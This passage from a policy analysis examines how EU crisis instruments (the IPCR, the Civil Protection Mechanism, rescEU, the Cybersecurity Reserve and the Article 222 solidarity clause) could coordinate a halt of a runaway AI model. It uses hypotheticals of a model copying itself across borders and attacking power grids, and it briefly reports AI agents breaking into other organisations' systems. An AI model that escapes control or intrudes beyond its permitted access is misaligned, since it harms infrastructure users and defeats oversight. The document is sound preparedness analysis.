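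Independent experts could check the developer's account. Hungary's October 2026 paper on losses of control also called for a team of independent evaluators, vetted and security-cleared in advance, Calea Europeană reported. Without such a team, the Presidency could bring a university professor into the IPCR at short notice but might be unable to show her the evidence it wanted her to assess.

### Where decisions are taken and what they oblige states to do

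In full mode, a roundtable prepares proposals for EU action but has no power to decide on that action. Coreper, the Council and the European Council decide on the proposals, according to the Council of the EU's *How does the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) mechanism work?* (2018). Each acts under its ordinary treaty powers, which activation does not expand.

If someone proposed that every member state withdraw a named model from service at six o'clock on Sunday evening, the proposal would go first to Coreper, which oversees the IPCR by default. The ambassadors can settle practical matters and find out which governments object, but under the treaties they can take only procedural decisions. Ministers in the Council could then approve a political statement that all 27 governments intend to withdraw the model, but it would not be legally binding. Each government would have to use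 its own national powers, and one that lacked them could sincerely support the statement but be unable to carry it out.

To issue an order binding states or companies, ministers would need a treaty article that allows it, usually a Commission proposal, and the majority that article requires. The heads of state or government could add political weight by meeting in the European Council, and the decision provides for its president's office to take part from activation.

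Under the decision, member states "shall endeavour" to supply relevant information in good time, which obliges them to try but does not guarantee that the information will arrive. The preamble cites the treaty rule that no state has to disclose information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A government whose defence ministry used the runaway model, or rented space in the data centre concerned, could reasonably rely on that rule and leave part of the questionnaire blank.

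The duty of sincere cooperation arguably requires a government at least to reply to questions about a model, but it would be hard to derive from that an obligation to halt the model. Activation does not require a state to adopt a roundtable's proposal, follow the majority's view, wait for the EU before acting, or send anyone to a data centre. The firmer duties in the decision fall on the Presidency and the EU's own services, which must consult, inform and write reports. On the three tests, then, the IPCR reliably convenes governments and can help them coordinate, but does not bind them.

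### The activations so far

The EU has used the IPCR for very different kinds of crises. The table shows the main uses from the Council of the European Union's list as of 8 October 2026.

| Subject | Mode and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Migration and refugees | Information-sharing, October 2015; full, November 2015 | Still in full mode |
| COVID-19 | Full, 2 March 2020, after a period of information-sharing | Ended 4 May 2023 |
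| Russia's war against Ukraine | Full, 27 February 2022 | Still in full mode |
| Earthquake in Türkiye and Syria | Full, after the earthquake of 6 February 2023 | Ended 2 May 2023 |
| Middle East | Monitoring, 16 October 2023; full, 19 October 2023 | Still in full mode; roundtables on Iran in March 2026 |
| Foreign interference in the European elections | Information-sharing, 24 April 2024 | Ended 25 June 2024; monitoring until June 2025 |
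| Ebola outbreak | Monitoring only, 1 June 2026 | Monitoring page open |
| Hantavirus outbreak | Information-sharing, first half of 2026 | Ended 3 July 2026; monitoring page open |

The Iran meetings of March 2026 did not need a new activation, because the one Spain started after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 was still running. Before the first activation, in 2015, officials used monitoring pages for events such as the wars in Syria and Yemen and the earthquake in Nepal. When the arrangements were new, de Miguel Beriain, Atienza-Macías and Armaza Armaza, in *The European Union Integrated Political Crisis Response Arrangements*, expected them to make Europe's crisis response more flexible. The record supports this, since the same procedure has served for an earthquake that lasted minutes and a migration crisis that has kept the IPCR in full mode for eleven years.

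The hantavirus case shows that information-sharing can start even when the risk is low. Hantaviruses do not pass easily between people, and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control rated the risk to the general population as very low when Cyprus activated the IPCR. The Presidency said the activation was a precaution and did not mean the danger had grown, according to Politis' *Cyprus Activates EU Crisis Mechanism to Monitor Hantavirus Outbreak*. The health and civil protection authorities were already exchanging information, and the activation gave them a central place to do it. It continued through the change of Presidency and ended three days into Ireland's term.

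If a hantavirus outbreak with a very low risk to the public can justify activating the IPCR, so can a credible report of an escaped AI model. A Presidency would not have to show that anyone had suffered harm, or even that harm was likely. The comparison is imperfect, because a European agency with years of experience in infectious disease could tell governments how serious the risk from hantavirus was. The Presidency might have to activate the IPCR for an AI model because nobody could give it a comparable rating.

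The IPCR came closest to dealing with AI when it was activated in April 2024. At a special meeting on 17 and 18 April, EU leaders asked the institutions and national authorities to cooperate on threats to the coming European elections, among them disinformation "including through artificial intelligence". Belgium, which held the Presidency, activated information-sharing mode six days later and ended it on 25 June, after the vote. It therefore used the IPCR before any damage was apparent, for a threat that consisted of information rather than physical harm. But AI was one of several tools in that case, the concern was with the people using it, and no one was proposing to switch off a model.

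The Council's list contains no activation for an AI incident, and a search of news coverage up to 4 December 2026 found none either. A Presidency could have considered one on some occasions. In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 22 October, officials discovered that someone had used AI in a cyberattack on the EU's own systems. The Commission confirmed this on 19 November, and its spokesman called it the first AI-assisted attack the EU had made public, according to the Vietnamese report *EU xác nhận bị tấn công mạng bằng trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Báo Quảng Ninh, 2026). The EU took some applications offline as a precaution, and a few were still not working four weeks later. Politico reported that the attack had lasted at least ten days and had affected translation, expenses and payroll tools, but the spokesman would not confirm these details.

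None of these incidents clearly needed ministers to get involved. The EU's own computer emergency team could deal with a damaged expenses system, and the companies could stop their own agents. Hantavirus did not clearly need ministers either, but health officials in Brussels are used to turning to the IPCR as a precaution, while the officials who supervise AI have not yet tried it.

### Exercises

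Officials could rehearse an AI emergency through the IPCR exercises provided for in the 2018 decision. The Presidency organises these exercises, and member states may join. Earlier ones have covered cyberattacks, natural disasters and hybrid threats (campaigns that mix methods such as cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation).

The 2026 exercise, EU Integrated Resolve, ran from 19 October to 20 November. The Brussels Times' *EU crisis exercise simulates 'hybrid threats' across borders* (2026) described scenarios inside and outside the Union. Participants first planned a military operation and coordinated help for citizens in trouble abroad, then worked through a hybrid crisis affecting several countries. The Brussels Times' *EU concludes major crisis drill tackling hybrid threats, NATO coordination testing* (2026) reported that they held political-level debates under the IPCR and practised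 managing the same crisis in parallel with NATO. The published accounts do not mention participants having to stop an AI system.

On the fourth day of the exercise, officials found a real AI-assisted intrusion into EU systems. The Commission confirmed it publicly the day before the exercise ended.

For the exercise, Greece set up a national response cell with representatives of the prime minister's office, twelve ministries, the armed forces, the national cybersecurity authority and the intelligence service, according to Τα Νέα's *Ισχυρή ελληνική παρουσία στην ευρωπαϊκή άσκηση «EU IR 26 (PACE)»* (2026). For a halt, Greece would need most of these people, as well as its AI supervisors and someone who could speak for the data-centre operators. A government that had never brought them together would probably spend the first hours of an emergency working out how to reach them.

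NATO's annual cyberdefence exercise, Cyber Coalition, ran for seven days in or around the week after 27 November, with about 1,800 participants from 29 allies and five partner countries. Ireland had more than 90 people in a Dublin barracks defending a simulation of its own energy grid, including 18 staff from the electricity company ESB and lawyers advising on working with other countries. One of the two Irish teams lost ground to the attackers for 10 or 15 minutes before recovering. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) described AI as "oddly peripheral to the action".

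Skills from such exercises would partly carry over to an AI emergency. A team that has practised restoring a power grid could use the same skills if an AI system had attacked the grid. But it would not have practised telling a company to shut down a lawful and profitable service, or agreeing with other governments on what time to do so.

### When to activate

Suppose that on a Friday evening the AI Office receives a report that a model may have copied itself to servers in three countries. Nobody has been harmed, and the developer is still investigating. If the Presidency starts information-sharing mode that night, officials can send a questionnaire and finish a first report during the weekend. By Monday, governments might know which of them have the legal power to act and where the copies are.

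The drawback of activation is publicity. News that the EU had activated its crisis mechanism over a rogue AI could frighten businesses into abandoning services that were working well. If the model were available to download, some people would hurry to save a copy before it disappeared, which would make the model harder to halt. If the report of a rogue AI turned out to be wrong, ministers might take the next one less seriously.

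A Presidency that feared these effects could open a monitoring page instead. The duty to inform the European Parliament applies to activations, so a page attracts less attention, although the Council has listed the Ebola page on its website. The drawback is that no one has to produce an ISAA report. Alternatively, the Presidency could activate the response and announce at the same time that the risk had not risen, as Cyprus did over hantavirus, which is easier with an independent agency's assessment.

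Past Presidencies have not always moved quickly. The IPCR was activated three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Spain opened monitoring nine days after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and moved to full mode after twelve. By then, EU leaders had held a videoconference and stressed the need for constant monitoring and coordination, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Middle East*. Belgium also activated the IPCR for elections within a week of a leaders' meeting. Waiting for a signal from leaders makes sense in a war or an election campaign that will last for months, but an AI model can be copied to another country in minutes.

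In the meantime, national governments would act on their own. One might order the model's withdrawal on Friday night, another might accept the developer's assurances, and a third might not yet have heard of the problem. Ministers who have announced a position on television find it hard to reverse on Monday, even if the ISAA report shows that they should.

Early activation does not prevent member states from diverging. The IPCR had been in full mode over the Middle East for more than two years when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 1 March 2026, two days before the first roundtable, France and Germany joined Britain in a noticeably tougher statement than the one the EU's 27 foreign ministers had agreed a few hours earlier, according to Reporter.gr's *Η διχασμένη Ευρώπη ψάχνει κοινή γραμμή απέναντι στα πλήγματα στο Ιράν* (2026). A quicker roundtable would hardly have changed that,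 because the governments disagreed about what they wanted. National border measures in 2015 and 2020 also diverged despite full activation.

The best argument for starting information-sharing early is that governments might disagree more about the facts than about their aims in the first days of an AI emergency, and a shared report can help with the facts. The Presidency can scale the response down at any time, and the hantavirus activation is a recent precedent for acting on a low risk. Full mode can wait until governments are preparing conflicting measures or ministers have a proposal to consider.

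The Presidency has some reason to be selective about activating the IPCR. It is already in full mode for three crises, and its reports come from staff who have other work to do. In a year like 2026, activating it for every misbehaving AI agent would exhaust them and lead governments to ignore the reports. The Presidency could reasonably hold off if the developer can still shut the model down everywhere by itself. If the developer cannot, and copies are running in more than one country, the Presidency would gain little by waiting for a clearer picture, because information-sharing mode is how it would get one.

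## Requesting help through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism

Governments may learn at an IPCR roundtable that a neighbour's hospitals are short of power, but the IPCR has no generators to send. A member state that needs equipment, teams or expert advice requests them through the UCPM, and can do so whether or not the Presidency has activated the IPCR.

Governments use the mechanism often, mostly for natural disasters. The Brussels Times' *EU marks 25 years of disaster response* (2026) reports more than 900 activations since 2001, by 160 countries and eight international organisations. Ten countries outside the EU also take part, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. In the summer of 2026, 12 activations for wildfires brought in 24 planes, 17 helicopters and 835 firefighters. A Czech helicopter flew to the fires near Bordeaux, according to Centrum.cz's *Požáry, pandemie, válka. Unie chce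 být lépe připravená na všechny typy krizí*.

### From the request to the arrival of help

A 2013 decision of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, amended four times since, sets out the procedure. Suppose an AI-driven attack has blacked out two regions of a member state in January. If the government thinks it will need help, it must warn the Commission without delay, so that the ERCC can alert other countries and start looking for equipment.

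The government then sends its request to the ERCC. Under Article 15, the request must be as specific as possible. Other countries can respond quickly to a request for thirty diesel generators with a stated size and connector type for three named hospitals, but they could do very little with a request for help against a rogue AI. The request lapses after 90 days unless the government gives new reasons for continuing it.

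The ERCC forwards the request to a contact point in every other member state, collects verified information about the situation and recommends what to send. It can also invite particular countries to send particular teams. Each country must promptly decide whether it can help and reply through a shared communication system. It can meet this obligation by refusing, but if it offers help, it must state what it is offering, on what terms and at what cost.

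The requesting state directs the help it receives. It could tell a Polish team which hospital to supply and forbid it to touch the hospital's own wiring, but the team leader would decide how to do the work. The Commission does not command any of the teams.

Article 15 also lets a state ask others to station teams or equipment on its territory temporarily before a disaster happens, "in exceptional situations of increased risk". If officials planned to cut a power supply shared by a data centre and a hospital, they could have generators in place beforehand.

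### Teams that governments can keep at home

Because improvised offers are unpredictable, governments also register teams and equipment in advance in the European Civil Protection Pool. The Commission certifies them and can help pay for upgrades and repairs. A government that takes this money usually commits the team to the pool for three to ten years.

Registration makes it easier to find help, but does not guarantee it. Under Article 11, the country that registered a team makes the final decision on whether to send it. The country can refuse to send the team or recall it because of an emergency at home, *force majeure* or, exceptionally, other serious reasons, as long as it informs the Commission.

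The mechanism works well when a disaster strikes one part of Europe and leaves the rest unharmed, as most fires and earthquakes do. It worked badly in late February 2020, when Italy asked for masks and other protective equipment at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Maurizio Massari, Italy's ambassador to the EU, wrote in Politico on 10 March that not a single member state had responded to the Commission's call. Janez Lenarčič, then the commissioner for crisis management, later told The Guardian that this was due more to a lack of equipment than to a lack of solidarity. Every government expected to need its own masks within weeks, and some soon banned mask exports.

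Help did arrive in April, when doctors and nurses from Romania and Norway travelled to Milan and Bergamo through the mechanism. But Italy needed the masks in February, when the other governments were least sure how many they would need themselves.

An AI emergency could easily produce the same reaction. If a model had broken into one country's power grid, neighbouring countries would have to assume that it could break into theirs. They would have good reason to keep their generators and best security engineers at home, and Article 11 would allow them to. The mechanism would be least reliable in an emergency that threatened several countries at once.

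### The rescEU reserve

The EU already had a partial answer to this problem in rescEU, a reserve of equipment and teams created in 2019 for disasters that national and pooled resources cannot handle. A recital in the amending law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Decision 2019/420* (2019), describes rescEU as a last resort. On 19 March 2020 the Commission added a stockpile of medical equipment. The first masks from it reached Italy, Spain and Croatia in early May, more than two months after Italy's request.

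A further amendment in 2021, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/836* (2021), lets the Commission buy or rent equipment itself in urgent cases. Normally, a member state acquires and hosts the equipment, and the EU pays to keep it ready.

The Commission decides whether to deploy rescEU equipment, in close coordination with the country requesting it and the country hosting it. If two countries want the same generators, the Commission chooses between them. The host country has agreed to this in a contract and may use the equipment for its own purposes only when it is not needed under the mechanism. This is the closest the mechanism comes to binding a government, although the obligation covers only equipment for which the government accepted EU money.

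| Source of help | Who decides to send it | Share of costs the EU can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Teams and equipment offered case by case | The country that owns them | Up to 75% of transport |
| European Civil Protection Pool | The country that registered them | Up to 75% of operating costs, including transport |
| rescEU | The Commission, with the requesting and host states | 75% of operating costs, or 100% for unlikely disasters with a high impact |

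National equipment that governments have temporarily lent to rescEU is an exception until 31 December 2027. The country that supplied it still decides on its deployment and can refuse because of an emergency at home, as it could with the pool. In an AI emergency in 2027, officials would therefore need to know which kind of rescEU equipment they were requesting.

The requesting state normally pays whatever the EU does not, unless the country providing the help agrees otherwise. An AI emergency might qualify for full EU funding as an unlikely disaster with a high impact, but the Commission defines those categories in separate acts. For environmental disasters, the decision allows the EU to pay the whole transport bill at first, and the state must then seek compensation from the polluter. The decision has no similar rule for AI developers, so a government that wanted a developer to pay for the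 generators would need another legal basis.

Masks and generators are easy to stockpile because they can sit in a warehouse until someone needs them. It would be much harder to keep a reserve of people who understand a particular AI model, because most of them work for its developer and their knowledge may be out of date within a year.

### What Article 196 allows the Union to do

The mechanism is voluntary partly because of Article 196 TFEU. Under that article, the Union encourages cooperation between member states, supports their work to prevent and respond to disasters, and promotes quick cooperation between their civil protection services. EU laws adopted for these purposes may not harmonise national laws.

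The Union can still create some obligations under Article 196. For example, the 2013 decision requires governments to give notice of disasters and reply to requests for help. These duties concern cooperation between governments and do not change national rules on what officials may do to a private company.

One member state might let a regional governor close a data centre in an emergency, while its neighbour requires a judge's warrant. A law based on Article 196 could fund joint exercises between the two countries, but it could not replace their procedures with a common one.

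Giving the Commission its own power to order a halt would require a different legal basis, such as the treaty rules on the internal market. Even if that power left national laws alone and so arguably harmonised nothing, an order to close a data centre would do more than support the member states.

The 2013 decision also defines a response narrowly, as action to address a disaster's "immediate adverse consequences". The mechanism's preventive work, such as risk maps and expert advice, would not stop a training run either.

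The line between causes and consequences arguably should not be drawn too sharply. A firefighting plane puts out the fire itself, so perhaps a foreign engineer could help shut down a dangerous model. The decision does not seem to rule this out. If a government had ordered a data centre to close under its own law, it could ask other countries for engineers to help disconnect the servers safely, and it would define their task.

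That may be the closest the mechanism could come to shutting down the model. The requesting state would still hold the legal authority, which would end at its border, so the engineers could not deal with a copy of the model in a neighbouring country unless that country also ordered a shutdown. The preamble to the original decision by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union also leaves actions on law and order and internal security to other EU laws, so the government probably could not use the mechanism to ask for foreign police.

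### What the mechanism could send

Generators are the most obvious help after an attack on a power grid, and Ukraine has received them through the mechanism. They can keep a hospital, a water pumping station or a mobile phone mast running while engineers repair the grid. A good request would also cover fuel, transport and people who can connect the generators. If the attackers still had access to the grid's control system, the power might fail again as soon as the engineers restored it.

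Communications could be just as important, because officials might be unable to reach hospitals or one another if telephone networks went down with the grid. The decision lets member states use emergency services from EU space programmes, including GovSatCom, which provides secure satellite communications for governments. Satellite links would also help if ordinary networks were working but officials suspected that an AI system was reading their messages. Someone would have to check that the ground equipment was not compromised too.

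Foreign medical teams could help if an attack disabled a hospital's computers. Without electronic records, staff work more slowly because they have to check allergies, doses and test results by hand. The teams could take over some of the other work, although they would not know the hospital and might not speak the language. The requesting state could also ask for medicines, or for help moving patients to hospitals with working systems. Meanwhile, technicians would have to restore the computers.

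Technical experts are the most interesting form of help for an AI emergency. Under Article 17, member states nominate experts and the Commission selects a team to assess needs, advise the authorities and coordinate the incoming help. The Commission can add staff from its own departments and other EU services, so someone from the AI Office could join. It can also bring in specialists from outside the usual list and arrange remote scientific support, which might suit an AI researcher who could examine the evidence without travelling.

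Such a team could tell a government which servers to isolate first, or warn it that a proposed power cut would destroy evidence. However, the experts would have no right to demand documents from the developer. If the developer refused to explain how its model worked, the experts would be advising the government with incomplete information.

The mechanism might be most useful to a government that was planning a halt and worried about the side effects. A minister might refuse to order a power cut that would leave a hospital without electricity, but might agree if there were generators outside and a medical team on call. This temporary help would also make the order easier to defend in court as proportionate, because the authorities would have taken steps to limit the harm.

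### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

A government that needed specialists to remove an intruder from its computer networks would probably get more help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve than from the UCPM. Regulation (EU) 2025/38, the Cyber Solidarity Act, created the reserve as a separate scheme. It consists of private security companies that the EU contracts in advance to respond to serious cyber incidents. ENISA runs it under an agreement worth €36 million over three years.

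National cyber crisis authorities and incident response teams can request this help, as can the computer emergency team for the EU's institutions. A hospital would have to go through its national authority. ENISA must reply to a member state within 48 hours. It prioritises competing requests by factors such as the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of it spreading to other countries.

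The reserve avoids part of the problem Italy had in 2020. A government does not have to wait for another government to volunteer its engineers, because the EU already pays for the companies' services. But those companies also have private customers who may need them in the same week, and €36 million would not pay for a long response in many countries at once. Some of the companies may also use AI tools that depend on the model governments want to stop.

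The responders would find out how the intruder got in, isolate the affected computers, preserve evidence and help to restore the systems. If a model had copied itself to a hospital's server, they could delete that copy with the hospital's permission. Deleting it would not affect copies elsewhere, and the responders would have no authority to enter another company's data centre to remove them.

Also, the reserve is available only for cyber incidents, so it would be of little use against a dangerous training run in a data centre whose computers were working as their owner intended. Under the regulation, the reserve complements the UCPM when a cyberattack also amounts to a disaster. The government could ask ENISA for responders and the ERCC for generators at the same time, though someone would have to tell each team about the other.

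### The proposed replacement

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 July 2025, would replace the 2013 decision. It would combine civil protection with EU funding for health emergencies from 2028 to 2034. The Commission considered merging all of the EU's preparedness programmes into a single fund but rejected this as unworkable.

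The proposed change most relevant to an AI emergency is a crisis coordination hub built on the existing Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC). The hub would support shared awareness of a crisis and preparation across sectors, according to the proposed articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)548* (2025). Member states would have to name a contact point for it, according to an Estonian government file, Riigikantselei's *ELi elanikkonnakaitse mehhanism ning liidu toetus tervisealasteks kriisideks valmisolekuks ja neile vastamiseks* (2025).

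The hub could help make up for the missing route for AI incidents, because officials from the AI Office, ENISA and the energy department could compare reports there before a problem had clearly become a civil protection matter. Whether they would depends on how the final text defines the hub's tasks and whether the AI Office must inform the hub.

The Council of the EU's *Rapport de la présidence sur l'état d'avancement des travaux* (2026), which Cyprus wrote in June at the end of its Presidency, describes governments' concerns about how the hub would relate to the ERCC and whether it would duplicate existing crisis structures. Cyprus drafted compromises that kept the ERCC at the centre and gave member states and the Council a say in the hub's work. It also proposed that the mechanism cover all natural and man-made risks but remain focused on managing consequences, leaving national security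 and defence to member states. Governments submitted more than 2,500 drafting suggestions and comments during the Presidency.

The proposal would also allow EU funding, under specific conditions, for crises that affect several sectors at once, which could help if an AI failure disrupted electricity, hospitals and banking together. But it still relies on Article 196 and the treaty articles on public health and the budget, so it could not give the hub a general power to order companies to stop an AI system.

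The European Parliament adopted its position on 12 November 2026, by 424 votes to 105 with 83 abstentions. It wants a budget of €12.42 billion rather than the €10.68 billion the Commission proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises*. Aurelijus Veryga, the Lithuanian member who presented the proposal to Parliament, mentioned cyber threats and disruption to critical infrastructure among the dangers it should address. Centrum.cz reported warnings that the reform would transfer more powers to Brussels.

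The governments agreed a partial negotiating position eight days later (Council of the EU, *MFF 2028-2034*, 2026). The position is probably partial because they are negotiating the funding in separate talks on the EU's long-term budget. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text, and the new rules are meant to apply from 2028, so the ERCC would have to manage without the hub in an AI emergency in 2027.

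## Invoking the solidarity clause

The UCPM depends on help that governments may refuse to send. Article 222 TFEU, the solidarity clause, is worded more strongly. If a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a disaster and asks for help, the others "shall assist it". An official facing a government that would not act against an AI system might therefore turn to the clause. No state appears to have invoked it since it took effect in December 2009, so she would have no precedent to follow.

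### The four paragraphs of Article 222

Paragraph 1 mainly sets out what the Union must do. It requires the Union and its members to act jointly "in a spirit of solidarity", and the Union to mobilise everything at its disposal, including any military resources that states have made available. For *The European Union's Solidarity Clause*, Myrdal and Rhinard (2010) interviewed 57 EU and national officials about the article soon after it took effect. They read the phrase "the Union and its Member States" as bringing the EU institutions into the response alongside governments.

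Paragraph 2 separately requires the other governments to assist the affected state when its political authorities ask, and to coordinate with each other in the Council. It does not specify how much help they must give, what kind or how soon.

If an AI-driven attack blacked out much of Portugal, paragraph 1 would require the Commission to use the tools it already has, such as the ERCC and the rescEU generators. Paragraph 2 would require Denmark to send aid of its own, even if the Commission's generators had already arrived.

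Paragraph 3 required the Council to adopt rules for applying the clause. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 June 2014* (2014), number 2014/415/EU, sets out those rules, but only for the Union's duty. Its first recital expressly excludes the duty of governments under paragraph 2, so Denmark would find nothing in the decision about what it owed Portugal.

Paragraph 4 requires the European Council to regularly assess the threats facing the Union, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under the 2014 decision, the leaders can ask the Commission, the High Representative and EU agencies for a report on a particular threat, such as loss of control over an AI system. Unless the leaders decide otherwise, the report may draw only on existing assessments and on what governments volunteer. It would bring together what the AI Office and the intelligence services already knew,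 but would not involve new tests of a model.

### From invocation to phasing out

Only the affected state can invoke the clause. The request must come from its "political authorities", a term the decision does not define, although a recital refers to a high-level political request. In practice that probably means a prime minister or a senior minister. A grid operator or a national cyber agency could not make the request.

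The decision allows a state to invoke the clause only if it has first used the "existing means and tools at national and Union level" and then considers that the crisis "clearly overwhelms" its capabilities. Portugal would therefore be expected to call on its own reserves, the UCPM and probably the EU Cybersecurity Reserve first.

Antonio-Maria Martino, an Austrian interior ministry official, points out in *The "Solidarity Clause" of the European Union* (2016) that the affected state alone judges whether it has met this condition. Nobody else can confirm that it tried other means first, so a government could invoke the clause without having tried any.

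This would help a government in an AI emergency, because it would not have to persuade the 26 other member states that the danger was real before they had to respond. The test also depends on what the affected state can do. A small country with few AI specialists might be overwhelmed by an attack that a larger neighbour could contain alone.

The procedure then runs as follows.

| Step | Who acts | In an AI-driven blackout |
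|---|---|---|
| Invocation | The affected state's political authorities | The prime minister notifies the Presidency and, through the ERCC, the president of the Commission |
| Activation | The Presidency | It activates the IPCR in full mode if it has not already done so, which also informs every member state |
| Finding help | The Commission and the High Representative | They identify useful EU instruments, such as generators, cyber responders and funds, and use them under the existing rules |
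| Military support | The same, with the EU Military Staff | They look for transport aircraft or army engineers |
| Advice and proposals | The Commission and the High Representative | They tell the Council whether existing instruments are enough and propose further measures if necessary |
| Phasing out | The affected state | It tells the Presidency and the Commission that it no longer needs the clause |

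The most important power for a halt is that the Commission and the High Representative can propose "exceptional measures not foreseen by existing instruments". An order to withdraw a model across the Union would be exceptional, but the right to propose such an order does not create the legal power to adopt it.

The safer reading of Article 222 is that an order to a company would need a different legal basis, possibly Article 122 TFEU on economic emergencies. *Managing Crises, Sharing Power* (Hollander and van Loon, 2026), a report for the Dutch institute Clingendael, describes the Council as deciding on the response by qualified majority after a joint proposal. If that applied to each emergency, the Council might be able to order a halt under Article 222 itself. But paragraph 3 ties the joint proposal to the general arrangements, which the Council adopted in 2014, and a recital in that decision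 adds that any new legal acts must follow "the relevant provisions of the Treaties".

Invoking the clause brings no new money, because funds must come from existing programmes within their normal annual limits. Soldiers can help with transport or repairs, but the decision "has no defence implications", so a military operation would need a separate Council decision.

The solidarity clause does slightly more for policing than the UCPM, whose law leaves internal security to other rules. Martino considers ATLAS, a network of national special police units. A 2008 EU decision allows these units to operate in each other's countries. If armed guards were keeping Portuguese police out of a data centre, Portugal could ask another state to send such a unit. The other state could accept, refuse or offer something different, and Martino concludes that invoking the clause would not change that.

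The affected state also decides when the response ends. The Presidency cannot end it just because other governments want it to, but under the decision the state should announce that it no longer needs help as soon as that is true. The Council must review the arrangements within twelve months of the end of the response.

### When the computers are outside the Union

Many of the computers that run leading AI models are in the United States. If a model on servers in Virginia caused the Portuguese blackout, Portugal could still invoke the clause, because the decision covers disasters that do harm in a member state, "irrespective of whether" they originate inside or outside the EU.

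When the Union uses the solidarity clause, it is bound by international law and may not "encroach upon the rights of non-Member States". It could send generators to Lisbon, but it could not order anyone to cut the power in Virginia. It would need the American authorities or the company to do that, and the clause obliges neither of them to act.

The harm must also occur in territory where the EU treaties apply. Fazio, in *The EU's Mutual Defence Clause*, explains that EU law applies in outermost regions such as Martinique but not in associated overseas territories such as Greenland. A cyberattack on a hospital in Martinique could therefore qualify, while the same attack in Greenland would not, even though Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark.

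The decision extends to infrastructure in a member state's territorial waters, exclusive economic zone or continental shelf. Its examples are oil and gas installations, but data cables or an offshore data centre would probably count too. The Commission and the High Representative had wanted to include ships in international waters and aircraft in international airspace, but the Council left them out of the final text. Martino doubts that Article 222 supports even the extension to offshore installations.

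### Whether the duty to assist is binding

The argument that Article 222, the solidarity clause, creates a binding duty starts with the word "shall", which the drafters chose over softer wording. The European Union's consolidated treaty text places the article in the part on external action, where the Court of Justice has limited jurisdiction over foreign and security policy. Martino argues that this limit does not extend to the solidarity clause. In theory, then, a government that refused to help could be brought before the Court for breaking EU law, through infringement proceedings.

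Supporters of this view can also cite the Court's OPAL judgment of July 2021. OPAL is a pipeline that carried Russian gas across Germany from the end of Nord Stream 1. In 2016 the Commission allowed Gazprom to use more of the pipeline's capacity, and Poland sued because it feared for the security of its own supplies. Poland relied on Article 194 TFEU, under which the Union's energy policy pursues its aims "in a spirit of solidarity". Germany replied that solidarity was a political idea that judges could not use to test a decision.

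The Court sided with Poland and upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision. It held that solidarity is a fundamental principle of EU law and that energy solidarity creates rights and obligations for both the Union and its members. Since Article 222 contains the same phrase and adds an explicit instruction to assist, it would be strange if it had less legal force. *The Mutual Defence Clause* (Bartmann and Jacobs, 2026) also invokes solidarity as a general principle of EU law, along with loyal cooperation and subsidiarity, when comparing the treaties' assistance clauses.

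The OPAL judgment may be of limited use to a member state seeking help under the solidarity clause. The Court required the Commission to examine how its decision would affect Poland and to weigh the interests involved, but it did not require anyone to deliver gas to Poland. The dispute also concerned an act of an EU institution, which a court can annul, whereas there would be no act to annul if Denmark sent nothing to Portugal.

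The opposing case rests mainly on Declaration 37, which governments attached to the Lisbon Treaty. It preserves "the right of another Member State to choose the most appropriate means" of meeting its solidarity obligation. Such declarations are not binding, but courts can use them to interpret the treaty. Martino reads this one as letting governments choose their means regardless of what measures the Union adopts, and probably even when the stricken state has asked for something specific.

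The 2014 decision requires the Union to rely on existing instruments as far as possible and to manage without additional resources. Most of those instruments are voluntary for member states, and the decision does not make them compulsory.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Myrdal and Rhinard accept that the declaration gives governments latitude but conclude that they must still assist. If Portugal asked for forty engineers, Denmark would break the treaty by ignoring the request, but probably not by sending only four. Fazio takes a similar view of the mutual defence clause, which she treats as an obligation of result that carries no disciplinary measures if a state does too little.

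The clause would be difficult to enforce. Myrdal and Rhinard found it hard to imagine a government being taken to court over it, and Martino notes that member states very rarely sue each other. An ordinary case takes years, although the Court can order interim measures. In May 2021 it ordered Poland to stop mining at Turów, a lignite mine near the Czech border, nearly three months after the Czech Republic had requested the order. The Czech case relied on environmental law. Poland kept the mine open despite a penalty of €500,000 a day, and the two governments settled in February 2022.

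### Whether assistance could include a halt

The Turów dispute resembles the hardest situation for the solidarity clause. Suppose the model attacking Portugal's grid is running in a Swedish data centre. Portugal has invoked the clause and told Sweden that the only help it needs is for Sweden to switch the model off.

Portugal's lawyers would have some good arguments that help Sweden gave by acting at home could count as assistance. Paragraph 1 refers to assisting a state "in its territory", but paragraph 2, which binds governments, omits those words. And if a village were flooding because a neighbour's sluice gate was open, most people would expect the neighbour to close the gate before sending sandbags.

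Portugal could also use the wording of Declaration 37 to support its own case. Sweden may choose the "most appropriate" means, but generators are hardly appropriate if the model brings the grid down again every time engineers restart it. The duty of sincere cooperation and the OPAL judgment would both support an argument that Sweden must at least take Portugal's interests seriously.

Sweden would answer that the declaration exists to stop one government from dictating another's response. The instruments listed in the 2014 decision provide or coordinate assistance, and nothing in them suggests that the drafters meant the clause to let one state close businesses in another. Sweden might add that a decision to send police into a Swedish data centre concerns its own law and order.

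Even if Sweden wants to help, Article 222 places no duty on the company that owns the servers, because it applies only to the Union and its member states. A Swedish minister would need a power under Swedish law or another EU act to order the company to shut them down. Without one, she could only ask the company to cooperate under the clause, or ask parliament for a new law.

No court has had to decide whether a state must halt an AI system at another state's request. A court would probably not find a general duty to do so, but it might well find that Sweden had to consider the request promptly and explain a refusal. The argument for a duty to do more would be strongest if Sweden already had a suitable legal power, the shutdown would impose little burden, and nothing else would stop the damage.

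Paragraph 2 would not cover a Swedish training run that had harmed no one, because Portugal would not yet be a victim.

### Terrorist threats and disasters

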